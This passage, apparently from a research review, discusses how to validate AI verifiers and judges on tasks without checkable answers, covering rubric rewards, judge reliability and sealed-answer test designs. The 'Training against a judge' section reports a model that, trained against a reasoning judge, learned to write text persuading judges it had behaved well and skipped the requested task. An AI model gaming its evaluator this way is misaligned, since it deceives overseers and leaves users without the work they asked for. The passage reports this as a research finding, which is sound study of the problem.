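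These models disagreed in much the same way as the two analysts of the sea defences, who accepted the same facts but weighed them differently. Cao and colleagues then kept each model's attribute judgements and learned new weights for them from a dataset's labels. This raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved. With 256 labels per dataset, changing the weights worked better than retraining the model in all four cases tested.

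An overseer could use this to fit a verifier to a stated set of priorities with a modest amount of human work. However, the ground truth was each dataset's own labels, which record the preferences of people or AI models, or a benchmark's criteria. Weights learned from these labels show what the raters cared about, but not whether they were right to care about it. Agreement was also much lower on the attributes that matter most to a verifier. When two models preferred different responses, they agreed 66.0% of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

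In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used no human ground truth to score 49 models on conversations about grief, loneliness and other troubles. They argue that progress on objective benchmarks doesn't reliably carry over to such conversations. Their main example is knowing when not to give advice, on which GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale. Telling GPT-5 to listen without trying to solve the problem raised its score by 3.46 points, so it seems to have had the ability without using it. The case for trusting these scores relies largely on agreement between models from different families, which is what Mukherjee and colleagues caution against. The scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40.

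### Training against a judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do badly when a model is trained to get high scores from it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using the model gpt-oss-120b as ground truth. They trained smaller judges to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that gpt-oss-120b gave to thousands of answers. They then used these judges to train other models on everyday requests, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

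Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The two types scored similarly on held-out answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, and a much smaller one that did scored 85.9.

Models trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge earned almost perfect scores from it, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with the smaller reasoning judge earned higher scores from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b. Giving the larger judge a rubric for each request raised its held-out score to 89.7, but training with it failed in the same way. The held-out test had ranked the judges in the wrong order, as one would expect from underspecification.

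The reasoning judges only appeared to succeed. When the researchers read 100 answers from one of the trained models, they found the same trick in all of them. Instead of doing what users asked, the model wrote text that persuaded the judge it had behaved well. The researchers warned gpt-oss-120b about the trick in its instructions, but it was still fooled. The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The small model scored 89.6% there for creative writing, above several far more capable models.

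Liu and colleagues discovered the problem because people read the answers. Anybody can see when a request for a short essay hasn't produced one, but a reader of a safety assessment might not notice that its argument was written to please a verifier. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because it used small models and an artificial set-up, and only one of the three models they trained did so well on Arena-Hard. It does show that a model used as ground truth can fail, and that adding a second model as judge won't necessarily reveal the failure.

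### Rubrics as rewards

The best evidence that developers can train models on open-ended tasks comes from rubrics, which break a broad judgement into specific criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric of seven to 20 items for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For a question about chest pain, an item might require the answer to recommend emergency care.

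In the simplest version, another model decides whether an answer meets each item. If item j has weight w<sub>j</sub>, and c<sub>j</sub> is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

r = Σ w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub> / Σ w<sub>j</sub>

Essential rubric items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that met one essential and one optional item but missed an important one would earn 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. An ordinary answer key is a rubric with one item, "matches the key". A second version, in which the judging model read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, worked slightly better.

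The researchers trained the medical models on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. The physicians' criteria were the ground truth. The table compares ways of producing the training reward.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
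| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubrics written without a reference answer are the most relevant to uncheckable tasks. They raised the score by eight points over a plain mark out of ten, roughly as much as a reference answer did on its own. A model apparently judges better when it has to decide what matters before it gives a mark. Reference answers added another four points.

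One weakness of the HealthBench result is that the same model, gpt-4o-mini, gave the training rewards and applied the physicians' criteria in the test. If it misjudges some kinds of answer, training could have exploited those errors and the test would have missed them. GPQA-Diamond, the science test with an answer key, doesn't have this problem, so the gain there is harder to dispute. Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report relative gains over a plain mark of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench.

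Rubrics also need a judge that can apply them correctly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs do this on research reports and on records of AI agents writing code, some of them very long. The judge saw one criterion at a time and said whether the work met it. To establish the correct answers, two groups of people separately labelled all 2,458 cases and then resolved their disagreements. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria the work didn't meet, so random guessing would score about 50.

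The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, and the human labellers averaged 94.5 against the final labels. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and the labellers 90.5. Current models can therefore apply a clear criterion to a long document about as reliably as trained people.

Peng and colleagues had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to measure it against. They also dropped criteria that called for a subjective preference. Most of what the original rubrics asked for can therefore be checked, but those rubrics came from benchmarks whose builders had already tried to write clear criteria. A report can also meet every criterion and still be wrong. If a rubric for the sea-defence memo required it to state and justify a discount rate, both analysts would pass.

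Transfer may work better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the reverse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on different kinds of prompt with different kinds of reward. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. Rewards from checked answers soon stopped improving open-ended work, whatever the prompts. Mathematics could be scored against answer keys, but the open-ended results depended on model judges. The models were also small and answered without extended reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that training on checkable tasks alone is enough. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checked answers with rubrics worked better than using either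 alone.

### Questions that experts can check and novices cannot

Researchers still need an answer to test transfer to an uncheckable task. One way to get it is to use a task that an expert can judge and a novice can't, an arrangement that Bowkis and colleagues propose for practice.

Suppose a team of programmers with no legal training builds a verifier for legal arguments. They may use mathematics, code and any legal question simple enough for them to judge. Experienced lawyers then grade 500 harder arguments and keep the grades secret until the verifier has scored the same arguments. GPQA is a ready source of simpler material, since its builders also looked for questions that skilled people from other fields get wrong even with web access.

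This design makes a task checkable by using experts' answers as the standard, so it works only where those answers are reliable. It would detect a verifier that approves whatever convinces a novice, because the lawyers would mark many of those arguments wrong, but it would miss one that approves whatever convinces an expert, because that verifier would fail only where expert judgement is itself flawed.

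The verifier may also have been trained on the field it is tested in. Language models are trained on law textbooks, even if their developers haven't read any, so a good score in law could reflect what the model learned from those textbooks. But no textbook explains how to judge whether an AI more capable than any existing one is safe. Removing a field from the training data, as Carlsmith suggests for string theory, would help, but it requires training a new model for the test.

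### Results newer than the training data

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tested their verifiers on 224 questions from American physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams. The exams were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. For each question, the verifier chose from 100 solutions, and the exam's answers were the ground truth. The process reward model (PRM) beat both the outcome reward model (ORM) and majority voting, as it had on the original mathematics problems. Lightman and colleagues concluded that the PRM could tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift".

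The questions were new but required the same kind of reasoning, and a new calculus question is as checkable as an old one. Recent research findings would be a harder test. Researchers could give the verifier the background to a study and several arguments about what the result will be, then compare the verifier's scores with the published result.

The published result then has to serve as ground truth, and it may be wrong. Suppose half the findings in a field are false. A verifier that judged every finding correctly would match the published conclusions only half the time, while one that accepted every finding would score 100%. Researchers could avoid this by using only findings that other teams have confirmed, but those take longer to appear and come mostly from fields where repeating a study is cheap.

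As with backtests, the answers can leak, because news of a result often spreads through talks and drafts before publication. Suitable new findings are also scarce. If a verifier judges 100 of them and gets 70 right, the standard error is 4.6 points, too large to distinguish it from a verifier whose true accuracy is 75%. By the time a few hundred have appeared, the developer has probably replaced the model.

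Researchers tend to publish on questions they could settle with the money and methods they had, so a verifier that scores very well on published questions might still do much worse on those nobody managed to settle.

### Answers sealed until later

In a third kind of test, the verifier's scores are recorded before its developers can see the answers, so they can't adjust the verifier to fit them. Outsiders can confirm this if the record is dated. A replication project could give the verifier the original papers before the new data come in. Software maintainers could review a set of code changes, as in METR's study, and withhold their decisions until the verifier had judged the same changes.

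A sealed test of replications would also include cases where experts are wrong. If a verifier doubted a finding that most specialists expected to hold up, and it didn't hold up, the verifier would have done more than predict specialists' opinions. A handful of such cases would prove little, since a verifier that doubted everything would get them right too. A few hundred cases, including findings that held up and findings that didn't, could distinguish a verifier that judges findings well from one that doubts them all.

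Somebody chose each question in this test because they knew an answer was coming, either from a replication already under way or from a maintainer who had agreed to review the code. Sealing the answers hides them from the verifier but doesn't make the sample any less selective. The developer can also use each set of questions only once. If they use the results to improve the verifier and then run it again on the same set, the answers have become training data.

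Researchers could reduce the remaining doubt by combining the three designs and ordering the questions by how hard they were to settle. If a verifier was right on 95% of questions that experts answered immediately, 94% of those they argued over for a week and 93% of those that took a year of experiments, an overseer would have some reason to expect it to do fairly well on slightly harder questions. If the figures were 95%, 85% and 70%, the overseer would have a strong warning that it might not. In either case, the trend could change once the questions have no known answers.

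None of these designs can test the choice of a discount rate. But economists could mark in advance which memos reach a conclusion that depends on the rate, and researchers could then check whether the verifier picks out the same memos and identifies the rate as the premise. A verifier that did this well would at least show a government which of its decisions calculation can't settle.
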